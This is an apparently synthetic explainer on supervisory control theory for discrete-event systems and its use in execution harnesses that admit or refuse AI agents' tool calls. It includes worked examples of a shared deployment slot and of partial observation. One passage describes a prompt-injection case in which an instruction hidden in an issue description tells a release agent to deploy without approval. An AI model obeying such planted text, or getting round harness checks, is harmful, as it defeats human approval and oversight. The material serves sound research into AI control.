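# Supervisory control theory as a framework for overseeing multi-agent AI

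## Events, languages and the idea of a supervisor

Supervisory control theory is a branch of control engineering for systems that change in discrete steps, such as a machine starting, a part reaching a buffer or a network losing a packet. Given a model of such a system and a description of the permitted sequences of steps, engineers can use the theory to compute a *supervisor*, a mechanism that keeps the system within those sequences. The supervisor blocks some steps at some moments and otherwise leaves the system alone. Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham founded the theory in the 1980s, with factories, traffic and computer systems in mind. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI agents, which act by sending requests to software tools. The theory is distinct from human supervisory control, which studies people who oversee automated machinery, and from the "supervisor agents" of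 some AI products, which are language models that assign tasks to other models.

### Where the theory came from

Around 1980, control theory dealt mostly with quantities that vary smoothly, as in a chemical process or the flight of a spacecraft, and described them with differential equations. Production lines, road traffic, databases and logistics did not fit this description. According to *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018), engineers in those areas relied on simulation, or wrote the control program by hand and alternated between trial and informal checking. They had no standard method for deriving the control logic, and often they did not clearly distinguish the controller from the thing it controlled.

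Ramadge and Wonham's proposal, first published in 1982, applied finite automata and formal languages from computer science to control problems. In their 2018 history, Wonham and his co-authors recall that computer scientists found the use of automata trivial, while control engineers found it impractical or irrelevant. One anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". The main paper came out in 1987, in the third journal to consider it. Industry has been slow to adopt the theory. In 2018, Wonham and his co-authors could cite only a few realistic applications, including the patient support system of an MRI scanner (a model with more than 6 billion states) and a canal lock at Tilburg in the Netherlands. They attribute the slow adoption partly to engineers' inexperience with automata, but more to a lack of industrial-strength software.

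### Events, automata and languages

Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, describes a discrete-event system as one whose state changes abruptly, at generally unpredictable times. The system stays in each state for some time, but the changes between states, called *events*, are instantaneous. Cai's *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2024) gives the example of an office printer, which can be Idle, Working or Broken. The event *start* takes it from Idle to Working, and either *auto_finish* or *manual_stop* brings it back. A *breakdown* takes it from Working to Broken, and *fix* returns it to Idle. In a later version, the owner may also *sell* a broken printer, which moves it permanently to a fourth state, Sold.

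A diagram of this kind is a *finite automaton*. It consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite set of events Σ, a transition function δ, an initial state q₀ and a set Qₘ of marked states. The transition function gives the state δ(q, σ) to which event σ leads from state q. The function is partial; for example, δ(Idle, *breakdown*) is undefined because an idle printer cannot break down. The modeller marks states that represent a completed task or, more loosely, a desirable condition. Cai marks Idle, Working and Sold, but not Broken. A system can continue from a marked state, as a busy printer does when it passes through Idle many times a day.

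Listing the automaton's events in order, starting from its initial state, gives a finite sequence such as *start, breakdown, fix*, which the literature calls a *string* or *word*. A *language* is a set of such sequences, and every automaton G has two. The generated language L(G) contains every sequence that G can produce from its initial state, including the empty sequence, in which no event has occurred. The marked language Lₘ(G) contains the sequences in L(G) that end in a marked state. For the printer, *start, breakdown* belongs only to the generated language, while *start, breakdown, fix* belongs to both.

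A *prefix* of a sequence is any initial part of it, including the empty sequence and the whole sequence. A generated language contains every prefix of each of its members, since a printer that has gone through three events must already have gone through the first two. A marked language often lacks some of these prefixes. Comparing the two languages shows whether a system can get stuck. An automaton is *nonblocking* if every sequence in L(G) is a prefix of some sequence in Lₘ(G), which means that it can still reach a marked state whatever has happened so far. The printer automaton is nonblocking. Cai also draws a blocking variant with one extra event, in which the owner dumps a broken printer and the automaton enters an unmarked Junk state with no way out.

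Event sequences record the order of events but not the time between them. Ramadge and Wonham accept this simplification where the property of interest does not depend on timing. Event sequences can express a requirement such as "never two at once", but "within ten minutes" needs one of the timed versions of the theory. Finite automata also cannot represent every language. For example, suppose one machine may remove only as many parts from a buffer as another has put in. If any number of parts may be waiting, an automaton needs a separate state for each number, and so infinitely many states.

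### Plant, legal language and supervisor

Control engineers call the system under control the *plant*, even when it is a communication protocol or a piece of software. They model it by its language, the set of all event sequences it can produce, good or bad, and usually represent that language as an automaton. The basic model has no probabilities, so any sequence that could happen belongs to the language, however unlikely.

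The *legal language* is the set of event sequences that the specification permits. Deleting a few unwanted states from the plant is sometimes enough to obtain it, but not when a rule depends on history. For example, one of Cai's specifications for the printer is that the owner should fix it after the first breakdown and sell it after the second. The printer is in the same Broken state both times, but a language can express the rule because different event sequences lead to that state.

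How a supervisor can enforce the rule depends on which events it can prevent. Those events are *controllable*, and all others are *uncontrollable*. Cai treats *start*, *manual_stop*, *fix* and *sell* as controllable, and *auto_finish* and *breakdown* as uncontrollable. An event may be classed as uncontrollable even if it is physically possible to prevent. Komenda and Masopust, in *Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, list faults and clock ticks as uncontrollable, but also high-priority events and events that a supervisor ought not to disable.

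Formally, a supervisor is a function f that assigns to each sequence s in L(G) a set f(s) of events that may happen next. Every f(s) must include all the uncontrollable events. This definition assumes that the supervisor observes every event. If its record is incomplete, f must assign the same set to any two sequences that look alike to the supervisor. For Cai's printer rule, f leaves out *sell* after the first breakdown and *fix* after the second. After the second breakdown a sale is the only event still allowed, but the supervisor cannot make the owner sell, and the printer may well stay broken and unsold for years. The founders chose the word "supervisor" for something that only disables events because a "controller" in control engineering conventionally forces things to happen.

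The plant running under its supervisor is the *closed loop*, and its language follows from two rules:

1. The empty sequence belongs to it.
2. A sequence s followed by an event σ belongs to it exactly when s belongs to it, σ is in f(s), and the plant can produce σ after s.

Each step must therefore be possible in the plant and allowed by the supervisor. After each step the supervisor updates the set of allowed events, which makes this feedback control. In practice the supervisor is usually a second automaton that moves in step with the plant and has a list of allowed events for each of its states. For the printer, this automaton would have to count the breakdowns.

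Ramadge and Wonham aimed for a *maximally permissive* supervisor, one that allows everything any other correct supervisor allows, because disabling every controllable event would often satisfy the specification trivially. Computing this supervisor from models of the plant and the legal language is called *synthesis*, and it replaces writing the control rules by hand.

### Language-model agents and their tools

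A large language model takes in text and puts out text. It becomes part of an agent when the software around it treats some of that output as requests for action. Such a request, known as a *tool call*, consists of the name of a program or service and its arguments, for instance a deployment service and the version of the software to release. The model only writes the request, so other software has to carry it out and return the result as text. The model then uses the result to produce its next request, and so on until the task ends.

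Engineers now call this surrounding software the *harness*. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the scaffold through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and produces effects outside itself. The term is loose, and *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) tries to define it with four conditions. A harness needs a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; some management of what enters and leaves the model's context window (the text it can take into account at once); and at least one control mechanism that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. De Macedo also distinguishes an agent harness, which acts during a task, from an evaluation harness, which runs a model through test tasks and scores the results afterwards.

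Supervisory control applies to De Macedo's fourth condition. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, use the term *execution harness* for the part of the harness that admits or refuses each proposed tool call. They trust this software but not the model, because the web pages, documents and messages that an agent reads may contain an attacker's instructions. Refusing a tool call amounts to disabling an event in the plant.

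Several agents working with the same tools also fit the rest of the theory fairly well. Cai's book lists "ChatGPT prompting" among its examples of discrete-event systems. Tool calls, tool results and human approvals occur at separate, unpredictable instants, and for many rules only their order matters. Gu and Zhu require the harness to process events one at a time even when several agents make proposals at once, so that the whole group produces a single sequence. The harness can refuse a tool call, a message or a write to memory, so these events are controllable, whereas tool outcomes, human decisions and outside incidents are not. The plant only needs to describe what the agents might do and in what order. It doesn't need to model the language model's reasoning, which nobody knows how to write down as a small automaton.

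This view of agents is suited to failures in which events happen in the wrong order or the wrong number of times. Gu and Zhu describe a release agent that should run tests and a security scan, obtain a human approval and only then deploy. An instruction hidden in the description of a software issue tells it to deploy immediately. An execution harness that tracks past events can refuse the deployment call because no approval has occurred, however the instruction is worded. Their other examples are an approval that an agent uses twice and a lock that two agents hold at once.

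### Two agents and one deployment slot

In a small example of the shared lock, agents 1 and 2 both release software through a deployment service with one slot, which only one of them may use at a time. Each agent is Idle, Queued or Running. Agent 1 goes from Idle to Queued by *call1*, its tool call for a deployment. It goes from Queued to Running by *run1*, when the service starts the job, and back to Idle by *done1*, when the job ends. Agent 2 has the corresponding events *call2*, *run2* and *done2*.

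The calls pass through the execution harness, which can refuse them, so *call1* and *call2* are controllable. Once a call has gone through, the job sits in the service's queue. The service later starts it without checking whether the other agent's job is already running. The harness cannot control when a job starts or ends, so the *run* and *done* events are uncontrollable. The example closely follows one in Ramadge and Wonham's survey, in which two users of a single resource each cycle through Idle, Request and Use. Ramadge and Wonham do not specify which events are controllable for their example.

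Since the agents act independently, the plant is the *shuffle product* of their two automata. Its states are pairs, and each event moves one agent and leaves the other where it is. (If the two automata had an event in common, both would have to move together when it occurred; the more general construction that covers this case is the *synchronous product*.) Three states for each agent make nine joint states, and in each of them either agent can move next:

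| Joint state (agent 1, agent 2) | If agent 1 moves | If agent 2 moves |
|---|---|---|
| (Idle, Idle), task completed | *call1* → (Queued, Idle) | *call2* → (Idle, Queued) |
| (Queued, Idle) | *run1* → (Running, Idle) | *call2* → (Queued, Queued) |
| (Running, Idle) | *done1* → (Idle, Idle) | *call2* → (Running, Queued) |
| (Idle, Queued) | *call1* → (Queued, Queued) | *run2* → (Idle, Running) |
| (Queued, Queued) | *run1* → (Running, Queued) | *run2* → (Queued, Running) |
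| (Running, Queued) | *done1* → (Idle, Queued) | *run2* → (Running, Running) |
| (Idle, Running) | *call1* → (Queued, Running) | *done2* → (Idle, Idle) |
| (Queued, Running) | *run1* → (Running, Running) | *done2* → (Queued, Idle) |
| (Running, Running), forbidden | *done1* → (Idle, Running) | *done2* → (Running, Idle) |

The plant starts in (Idle, Idle), which is its only marked state because the task counts as completed when neither agent has a job outstanding. The sequence *call1, run1, done1* is therefore in the marked language, while *call1, call2, run1* is only in the generated language. Under the specification, the two agents must never both be Running, so the legal language consists of all sequences that never pass through (Running, Running). The shortest illegal sequences are the six orderings of *call1*, *run1*, *call2* and *run2* in which each agent calls before it runs.

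Without a supervisor, the plant is nonblocking. Even from (Running, Running), two *done* events lead back to (Idle, Idle), though by then two releases have already collided. After each sequence, a supervisor has four options: allow both calls, only *call1*, only *call2*, or neither. If it allows neither from the start, the agents never collide, but they never deploy anything either. The closed loop still counts as nonblocking because it never leaves its marked state. Most people would first think of holding back *run2* while agent 1 is Running, but the supervisor can't do this because it can only block calls.

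## Controllability: computing the least restrictive supervisor

In the deployment example, the harness cannot stop the *run* events, so once agent 1 is Running and agent 2 is Queued, the two releases may collide whatever the supervisor does. The supervisor therefore has to act earlier, which also prevents some event sequences that would have been legal. Ramadge and Wonham's central results concern which legal sequences it must prevent.

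### Which languages a supervisor can enforce

Let K be a language whose sequences the plant can all produce, and let pr(K) be the set of prefixes of those sequences. If Σu is the set of uncontrollable events, K is *controllable* when

pr(K)Σu ∩ L(G) ⊆ pr(K)

Here pr(K)Σu contains every member of pr(K) followed by one uncontrollable event. The intersection with L(G) removes the sequences that the plant cannot produce, such as one in which a job ends before it has started. All the remaining sequences must lie in pr(K). This means that if the plant has kept to K so far, no uncontrollable event can take it outside. The condition leaves out controllable events because the supervisor can disable the ones that lead outside.

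The legal language of the deployment example fails this test. The sequence *call1, call2, run1* is legal, but the uncontrollable event *run2* can follow it in the plant, leaving both agents Running. Komenda and Masopust warn that "controllability" means something else in classical control theory, where it concerns the states to which a controller can steer a system. In supervisory control it is a property of a language, and it is closer to what control engineers call invariance, which means that a system cannot leave a given region.

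In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham reduced the question of whether a supervisor exists to a question about controllable languages. The theorem, as Ramadge and Wonham restate it in their survey, concerns a nonempty language K inside the plant's marked language Lₘ(G), so that every sequence in K ends with a completed task. A supervisor exists that keeps the closed loop nonblocking and makes K its marked language if and only if

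1. K is controllable, and
2. pr(K) ∩ Lₘ(G) = K.

The proof also yields the supervisor. Suppose that some supervisor f achieves K without blocking, so that the closed loop generates exactly pr(K). Take any sequence s in pr(K) and any uncontrollable event u that the plant can produce after s. Since f(s) must include all uncontrollable events, u can happen in the closed loop, so su is also in pr(K) and K is controllable. The second condition follows because the supervisor does not affect which sequences count as completed. The marked language of the closed loop therefore consists of the sequences in pr(K) that the plant marks, and by assumption that language is K.

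For the other direction, suppose that K meets both conditions, and let the supervisor allow

f(s) = Σu ∪ {σ ∈ Σc : sσ ∈ pr(K)}

where Σc is the set of controllable events. It allows everything it cannot prevent, plus every controllable event that keeps the plant within pr(K). The closed loop then generates exactly pr(K), by induction on the length of the sequence. The empty sequence belongs to both languages. If s belongs to both, a controllable event σ can follow s in the closed loop exactly when sσ is in pr(K), because f was defined that way. An uncontrollable event can follow s whenever the plant can produce it, and controllability ensures that the result is still in pr(K). By the second condition, the completed sequences of the closed loop are those of K, and every sequence it generates is a prefix of one of them, so it never blocks.

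The second condition seldom causes trouble. It fails, for example, if K counts the task as complete only after both agents have deployed, while the plant also marks the moment when one has deployed and the other has not yet called. Komenda and Masopust fix this by using pr(K) ∩ Lₘ(G) as the new specification. Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai (2026), in *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, avoid the condition by letting the supervisor mark which sequences count as completed, so that controllability alone is enough. The theorem is simpler if completion does not matter. A supervisor can then make the closed loop generate a nonempty language K exactly when K contains all its own prefixes and is controllable.

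### Why there is a largest controllable sublanguage

When the legal language is not controllable, the supervisor has to enforce a smaller, controllable language within it. There are usually many to choose from, and it isn't obvious that one is best, because two supervisors might each allow something the other refuses, with no correct supervisor allowing both.

The union of controllable languages is controllable. Let K₁ and K₂ be controllable, and let s be a prefix of a sequence in their union. Then s is a prefix of a sequence in K₁ or in K₂; say it is K₁. If the plant can produce an uncontrollable event u after s, then su is in pr(K₁) because K₁ is controllable, so su is also a prefix of a sequence in the union. The same argument works for any number of languages, even infinitely many, so the union of *all* controllable languages inside K is controllable. This union lies inside K and contains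 every other controllable language that does. It is the *largest controllable sublanguage* of K (called "supremal" in the literature), and the supervisor that enforces it is maximally permissive.

In the deployment example, one controllable language contains the sequences in which only agent 1 ever deploys, and another contains those in which only agent 2 does. Their union allows more sequences than either and is still free of collisions, because whichever agent calls first keeps the slot permanently. The largest controllable sublanguage also lets the agents take turns.

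To illustrate how uncontrollable events limit what a supervisor can allow, Liu and her co-authors describe a robot that may drift at certain points on its way to a goal. The drift is an uncontrollable event *d*. Three event sequences reach the goal safely: *acb*, *adf* and *bcf*. During *acb*, however, the robot could drift into a danger zone after *a* and *c*, just before *b* takes it to the goal. The supervisor cannot prevent the drift, so it must disable *c* after *a*. The largest controllable sublanguage is therefore {*adf*, *bcf*}, which excludes *acb* even though the robot might well have completed it without drifting.

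If K satisfies the theorem's second condition, so does its largest controllable sublanguage. If the sublanguage were missing a completed sequence that was already one of its prefixes, adding that sequence would create no new prefixes. The enlarged language would still be controllable, so the original sublanguage would not have been the largest. The largest controllable sublanguage can be empty, though, in which case no supervisor satisfies the specification.

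Ramadge and Wonham stress that a best solution is not guaranteed. Some extensions of their model, such as those with communication delays or simultaneous events, have none. Where a best solution exists, a program can target it instead of searching among rival candidates.

### The algorithm

In *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, Wonham and Ramadge describe the largest controllable sublanguage of a specification K as the largest fixed point of an operator Ω, meaning the largest language that Ω leaves unchanged. Given a language J, Ω keeps the sequences of K that have no prefix from which an uncontrollable event leads out of pr(J), the set of prefixes of J. The computation starts from K₀ = K and repeats Kⱼ₊₁ = Ω(Kⱼ), producing smaller and smaller languages. It stops after finitely many steps if finite automata represent both the plant and the specification.

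On automata, the computation amounts to deleting states. The program first combines the plant and the specification into one automaton, whose joint states record where the plant is and how much of its history matters to the specification. For the printer, that is the number of breakdowns so far. The deployment example needs no such addition, and its nine joint states are enough. The program then proceeds as follows:

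1. Delete every forbidden state.
2. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state, and repeat until no such state is left.
3. Delete every state from which the remaining transitions no longer lead to a marked state.
4. If the last step deleted anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

If the program deletes the initial state, no supervisor exists. Otherwise, the supervisor follows the plant through the remaining states and disables each controllable event that would lead to a deleted one. This supervisor is maximally permissive because the program deletes only states from which the supervisor could not stop the plant from violating the specification, or from which the plant could no longer complete its task within the specification.

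The search for blocked states finds both deadlocks and livelocks. In a deadlock, no further event is possible and the task is incomplete. In a livelock, events keep occurring, but the system moves forever among states that do not mark a completed task. The algorithm checks whether a marked state is still reachable, because checking only for states with no exit would miss livelocks.

The two kinds of deletion have to alternate because each can make further deletions of the other kind necessary. Suppose an agent's release can fail halfway. An uncontrollable event *fail* takes the agent from Running to Stuck, and the only way out of Stuck is a controllable event *overwrite*, which leads to a forbidden state. After the program deletes the forbidden state, no uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state, because *overwrite* is controllable. But the agent can no longer get from Stuck to Idle,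 so the program deletes Stuck. The uncontrollable event *fail* now leads from Running to a deleted state, so on the second round the program deletes Running, and then Queued, since *run* is also uncontrollable. Only Idle remains, and the supervisor has to refuse the first call. If the program had stopped after one round, the supervisor would have let the agent start a release that might leave it permanently stuck.

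Ziller and Schneider mention in *Reducing Complexity of Supervisor Synthesis* that Ziller and Cury tried in 1994 to handle uncontrollable events and blocking in a single pass. This approach was faster, but it did not guarantee supervisors free of livelocks.

In the worst case, the standard algorithm takes time proportional to |Q|²|Σ|, where |Q| is the number of joint states and |Σ| the number of events. Every round except the last deletes at least one state, so the number of rounds cannot much exceed |Q|, and each round examines at most |Q||Σ| transitions. For the deployment example, the bound is only 9² × 6 = 486. If blocking is not a concern, a single backward sweep from the forbidden states is enough, and it takes time proportional to |Q||Σ|. Ziller and Schneider extended this linear bound to a larger class of problems, including many in which blocking matters. On the rest, their method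 still takes quadratic time but needs fewer rounds than earlier methods. The main obstacle in all these cases is the size of |Q|, which multiplies with every agent added to the plant.

Ramadge and Wonham's illustration is a maze of five rooms, numbered 0 to 4, with separate doors for a cat and a mouse. The supervisor can shut every door except one, which the cat uses between rooms 1 and 3. The cat starts in room 2 and the mouse in room 4. They must never be in the same room, and it must always remain possible for both to return to where they started. Five of the 25 joint positions are collisions. The supervisor must also prevent two more, from which the cat could reach the mouse through the door that cannot be shut. The search for blocked states then removes the position with the cat in room 0 and the mouse in room 3, because every move from it leads either to a collision or to a position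 from which that door leads to one. In the end, only six of the 25 positions are reachable. Either animal may leave its starting room, but while it is out the other must stay shut in its own.

### The deployment slot, solved

The deployment example follows the same procedure, with *call1* and *call2* as the only controllable events:

| Deleted joint state (agent 1, agent 2) | Reason |
|---|---|
| (Running, Running) | The specification forbids it |
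| (Queued, Running) | *run1* leads to (Running, Running) |
| (Running, Queued) | *run2* leads to (Running, Running) |
| (Queued, Queued) | *run1* leads to (Running, Queued), and *run2* to (Queued, Running) |

Five joint states remain: (Idle, Idle), (Queued, Idle), (Running, Idle), (Idle, Queued) and (Idle, Running). No uncontrollable event leads from any of them to a deleted state, and (Idle, Idle) is reachable from all of them, so the program stops. The supervisor must refuse *call2* while agent 1 is Queued or Running, and *call1* while agent 2 is Queued or Running.

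The harness refuses agent 2's call while agent 1 is Queued because it cannot intervene once both jobs are in the queue. The refusal might look overcautious, since no job is running yet and the collision it prevents is still two steps away.

Although the computation leaves five joint states, the supervisor needs only two, "free" and "taken". It moves to "taken" when it allows a call, refuses every call while the slot is taken, and returns to "free" at the next *done* event. This is an ordinary software lock, and the supervisor for the maze reduces to two states in the same way. The synthesis adds a proof that the agents must acquire the lock at the call, not at the start of the job, and that no looser rule would be safe. Shrinking a supervisor like this is optional. Ramadge and Wonham report that finding the smallest one is NP-complete in general, so no known method does it in polynomial time,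 and they consider a clear structure more valuable than a minimal number of states.

The outcome depends heavily on which events the harness can refuse:

| Events the supervisor can refuse | Joint states left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both calls and both *run* events | 8 | Both agents may queue; only the second job's start has to wait |
| Both calls | 5 | The second call has to wait |
| Only *call2* | 3 | Agent 1 deploys freely; agent 2 never deploys |
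| None | 0 | No supervisor exists |

If the *run* events were controllable, the program would delete only (Running, Running), because no uncontrollable event would lead there. One job could then wait in the queue while the other ran. This model would fit a deployment service that let the harness hold back a queued job. In the third row, agent 1's calls bypass the harness. Any call by agent 2 might coincide with one by agent 1, so the supervisor can protect the slot only by refusing all of agent 2's calls.

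All of this assumes a correct model of the plant. Liu and her co-authors study what to do when engineers have no model, only some observed event sequences, a record of which sequences completed a task, and some sequences known to be impossible. They look for a supervisor that works for every plant consistent with these data. In the robot example, infinitely many automata fit a single observed route. Further observations rule out some of these automata, but the supervisor can only permit completed sequences that the engineers have already observed.

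### What refusals cannot achieve

Maximal permissiveness rules out a supervisor that needlessly refuses every call, but it doesn't ensure that anything useful happens. A maximally permissive supervisor allows every event it safely can, but the plant may still produce none of them.

In *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (2016), Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues explain this with a coffee machine that can grind, brew and pour. It has two recipes: grind once and then brew twice, or grind twice and then brew three times. The supervisor forbids brewing before the first grinding step and never allows a third grinding step. After the first grinding step, it allows the machine either to grind again or to start brewing, and something outside the model determines which happens. Nonblocking guarantees only that the machine can always still make a cup of coffee. It may never do so, because nothing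 in the model makes it grind at all.

The same gap appears in the deployment example. The supervisor cannot make an agent call or a job finish. It also permits agent 1 to call again immediately after each release, so agent 2 may never get a turn. Every finite stretch of that behaviour is legal and free of collisions, so the largest controllable sublanguage contains it. Researchers in reactive synthesis, a neighbouring field, can specify a stronger requirement such as "every request is eventually granted", which cannot be stated in the basic form of supervisory control.

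Some engineers object that the model is unrealistic. Balemi and colleagues, who applied the theory to semiconductor processing equipment in 1993, argued that most real systems respond to commands rather than generating events spontaneously until something stops them. The original assumption is more natural for AI agents, since a language model produces tool calls that the harness did not request. The deployment service, however, responds to commands, like the systems Balemi and colleagues described.

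### Required events

A supervisor can be safe and still leave out an option that people depend on. *The Similarity Control Problem with Required Events* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a check-out scanner. After a customer scans an item, the scanner enters one of two states, and the model doesn't determine which. In one state the customer can bag the item or cancel the purchase, but in the other they can only bag it. The specification offers both options after every scan. In the conventional version of this problem, a supervised scanner that sometimes lacks the cancel option is acceptable, because the specification permits everything it does.

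Wang and her co-authors therefore let the designer declare certain events *required*. Whenever the specification offers a required event, the supervised system must offer it too. They give a necessary and sufficient condition for such a supervisor to exist and a method for computing a maximally permissive one. Declaring an event required does not make it happen, and a supervisor cannot add an option that the plant lacks. No supervisor meets the stronger requirement for the scanner, because starting and scanning are uncontrollable and the machine can't be kept out of the state that lacks a cancel option. The shop would have to change the scanner itself.

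In the deployment example, a designer might want each agent to be able to call whenever it is Idle. No supervisor could meet this requirement safely, because every safe supervisor sometimes refuses a call. A required event has much the same effect as an uncontrollable one, because the supervisor cannot refuse either.

### Forced events

The other extension lets the supervisor cause events as well as prevent them. In *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024), Reniers and Cai add a set of *forcible* events, which the supervisor can bring about. Forcing an event pre-empts any others that might have happened, including uncontrollable ones. An event may be forcible, controllable, both or neither. A pedestrian can hurry across the street or decide not to cross, so crossing is both. Air traffic control can order a plane to land soon but cannot keep it in the air forever, so landing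 is forcible but not controllable.

With forcing, a language K no longer has to be controllable everywhere. After each sequence s in pr(K), one of two things must hold:

- every uncontrollable event that the plant can produce after s keeps it within pr(K), as before; or
- at least one forcible event keeps it within pr(K), and K allows no other kind of event after s.

The second clause includes this restriction because when the supervisor forces an event, nothing else can occur instead. Reniers and Cai prove that this weaker property is necessary and sufficient for a nonblocking supervisor with forcing to exist, and that unions preserve it, so there is still a largest enforceable language. If an uncontrollable event leads from a state to a deleted one, their algorithm keeps the state as long as some forcible event leads from it to a state that remains. The algorithm also has to record which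 states depend on forcing, because a later round may delete the state that the forced event leads to. Its worst-case complexity is the same as that of the standard algorithm.

One of their examples is a line of two machines, in which the first machine must finish a part and the second must start on it before the first finishes another. Finishing is uncontrollable, so a conventional supervisor keeps the first machine from starting while a finished part is still waiting. A supervisor that can force the second machine to start can let the first one begin earlier, then make the second take the waiting part before the first finishes the next.

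Forcing would also change the solution for the deployment slot. If the harness could end a running job at once, *done1* and *done2* would be forcible. When agent 1 is Running and agent 2 is Queued, the harness could then force *done1* before *run2* occurs, so (Running, Queued) would no longer have to be deleted. The same goes for (Queued, Running), and then for (Queued, Queued). Eight joint states would remain, as many as with controllable *run* events, but this supervisor is much less attractive because the harness cuts agent 1's release short when agent 2 makes a call during it. Maximal permissiveness depends only on which event sequences are allowed, not on how much anyone values them. A designer who objects to interrupted releases has to write that into the specification.

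Forcing also assumes that the forced event will occur before the uncontrollable one, but the model contains no times to check this against. In electricity grids the assumption at least has a physical basis. Al-Rousan, Wang and Lin (2025), in *Modular Control of Discrete Event System for Modeling and Mitigating Power System Cascading Failures*, treat the tripping of an overloaded line as uncontrollable and load shedding, which cuts off some consumers, as forcible. Shedding load in time keeps one failure from setting off the next. They simulated the method on standard test grids with 30, 118 and 300 nodes and found it effective. They divided the work among local controllers partly because a central one might compute its answer too late.

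Engineers could already represent forcing in the original theory by transforming the plant model. Reniers and Cai object that the transformation can add states and that engineers have to apply it to the combined automaton rather than to the small component models they write. Their direct method also has a limit, because the computed supervisor may list several events suitable for forcing, while a real controller can force only one at a time. If the supervisor must specify only one event to force, a maximally permissive supervisor does not exist in general.

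The guarantee of a single best supervisor also depends on the supervisor observing every event. In *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, Tong and Cai (2026) study a supervisor that can only force events and does not observe all the events that occur. It must make the same forcing decision after any two sequences it cannot distinguish, even if the forced event prevents harm after one and needlessly pre-empts a legal event after the other. They prove that unions then no longer preserve enforceability, so a unique most permissive supervisor generally does not exist.

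## Observability: supervising from an incomplete record

The lock on the deployment slot returns to "free" when a job ends, so it works only if the *done* events reach the harness. Some deployment services would not report them. The harness then has an incomplete record, and different histories can produce the same record. Ramadge and Wonham's existence theorem doesn't cover this case, because it lets the supervisor react differently to any two event sequences. Two papers extended the theorem in 1988: Feng Lin and Wonham's *On observability of discrete-event systems*, and *Supervisory control of discrete-event processes with partial observations*, by Cieslak, Desclaux and colleagues at Berkeley, which used communication protocols as its example.

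### Erasing what the supervisor cannot see

Let Σo be the set of observable events, and write ε for the empty sequence. The *natural projection* P turns an event sequence into the record it leaves:

- P(ε) = ε
- P(sσ) = P(s)σ if σ is observable, and P(sσ) = P(s) if it is not.

If the *done* events are unobservable, P erases them, so *call1, run1, done1, call1* becomes *call1, run1, call1*. An erased event leaves no blank in the record, so the supervisor cannot tell that anything is missing. P⁻¹(w) is the set of all sequences whose record is w.

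Ramadge and Wonham also allow a coarser record, in which two different events appear under the same name. For example, the deployment service might report that a job has ended but not whose it was. This would do no harm here, because the lock never lets both agents have a job outstanding at once, so the supervisor can work out which one has finished.

Since the supervisor has to treat look-alike sequences the same way, trouble arises when P(s) = P(s′) but an event ought to be allowed after s and refused after s′. A language K is *observable* if this never happens. More exactly, take any two sequences s and s′ in pr(K) with the same record, and any controllable event σ. Observability requires that

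if sσ ∈ pr(K) and s′σ ∈ L(G), then s′σ ∈ pr(K).

By the 1988 theorem, a supervisor can make the closed loop generate a nonempty language K that contains all its own prefixes exactly when K is controllable and observable. *Deterministic and Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates the version for completed tasks, which needs the same extra condition as before, pr(K) ∩ Lₘ(G) = K, and ensures that the closed loop is also nonblocking. Tong and Cai point out that neither controllability nor observability implies the other, so engineers have to check both.

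The proof extends the fully observed case by requiring the supervisor to make the same decision after sequences that look alike. Suppose that a supervisor achieves K, that s and s′ look alike, and that σ is a controllable event with sσ in pr(K). The supervisor must allow σ after s, so it also allows σ after s′. If the plant can produce σ there, s′σ belongs to the closed loop and therefore to pr(K), so K is observable. For the other direction, let the supervisor allow a controllable event after the record w if that event is legal after at least one sequence in pr(K) with that record. If K is observable, the event is then legal after every other such sequence where it can occur. Lin and colleagues compare this optimistic rule with a cautious one, which allows an event only if no sequence with that record makes it illegal. When K is observable, the two rules give the same decision for every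 event that the plant can produce at that point.

### The deployment slot without *done* events

With full observation, the two agents could take turns under the largest controllable sublanguage. If the service does not log *done1* and *done2*, that language is no longer observable. The supervisor should refuse *call2* after *call1, run1* and allow it after *call1, run1, done1*, but its record is *call1, run1* in both cases, so it has to refuse *call2* in both.

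Waiting doesn't help the supervisor, because the only later event that could reveal the end of agent 1's job is another *call1*. Agent 1 can make that call only from Idle, so it proves that the earlier job has ended, but it also puts a new job in the queue. Whichever agent calls first can therefore keep deploying as often as it likes, and the other never gets a turn. The closed loop is still nonblocking and free of collisions, so the missing events reduce the agents' flexibility without making the system unsafe.

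Other gaps in the log matter less. If the service reports the *done* events but not the *run* events, the supervisor works as before, because the two-state lock doesn't use the *run* events. If it reports *done2* but not *done1*, agent 2 can deploy and release the slot repeatedly until agent 1 first calls. After that, agent 2 can never use the slot again.

### Two supervisors, neither of them best

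Taking unions of languages preserves controllability, so a fully observed plant has a single most permissive supervisor, but it does not always preserve observability.

Suppose an agent can send a message, *a*, which the harness does not log, and may then make a deployment, *b*, which the harness does log. The plant can produce four sequences: ε, *a*, *b* and *ab*. Either event alone is legal, but a deployment after the message is not, perhaps because the message asks a colleague to start editing the live database. The legal language is therefore {ε, *a*, *b*}. It is controllable because the harness can block either event, but it is not observable because ε and *a* leave the same empty record, and *b* is legal only after ε.

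One correct supervisor blocks the message and allows the deployment, which gives the language {ε, *b*}, while another blocks the deployment and allows the message, which gives {ε, *a*}. Both languages are observable. Neither contains the other, and their union is the legal language, which no supervisor can achieve. Under partial observation, "maximally permissive" can therefore mean only that no other correct supervisor allows everything this one allows and more. There may be several such supervisors, and the theory gives no basis for choosing among them, so somebody has to decide here whether the message or the deployment matters more.

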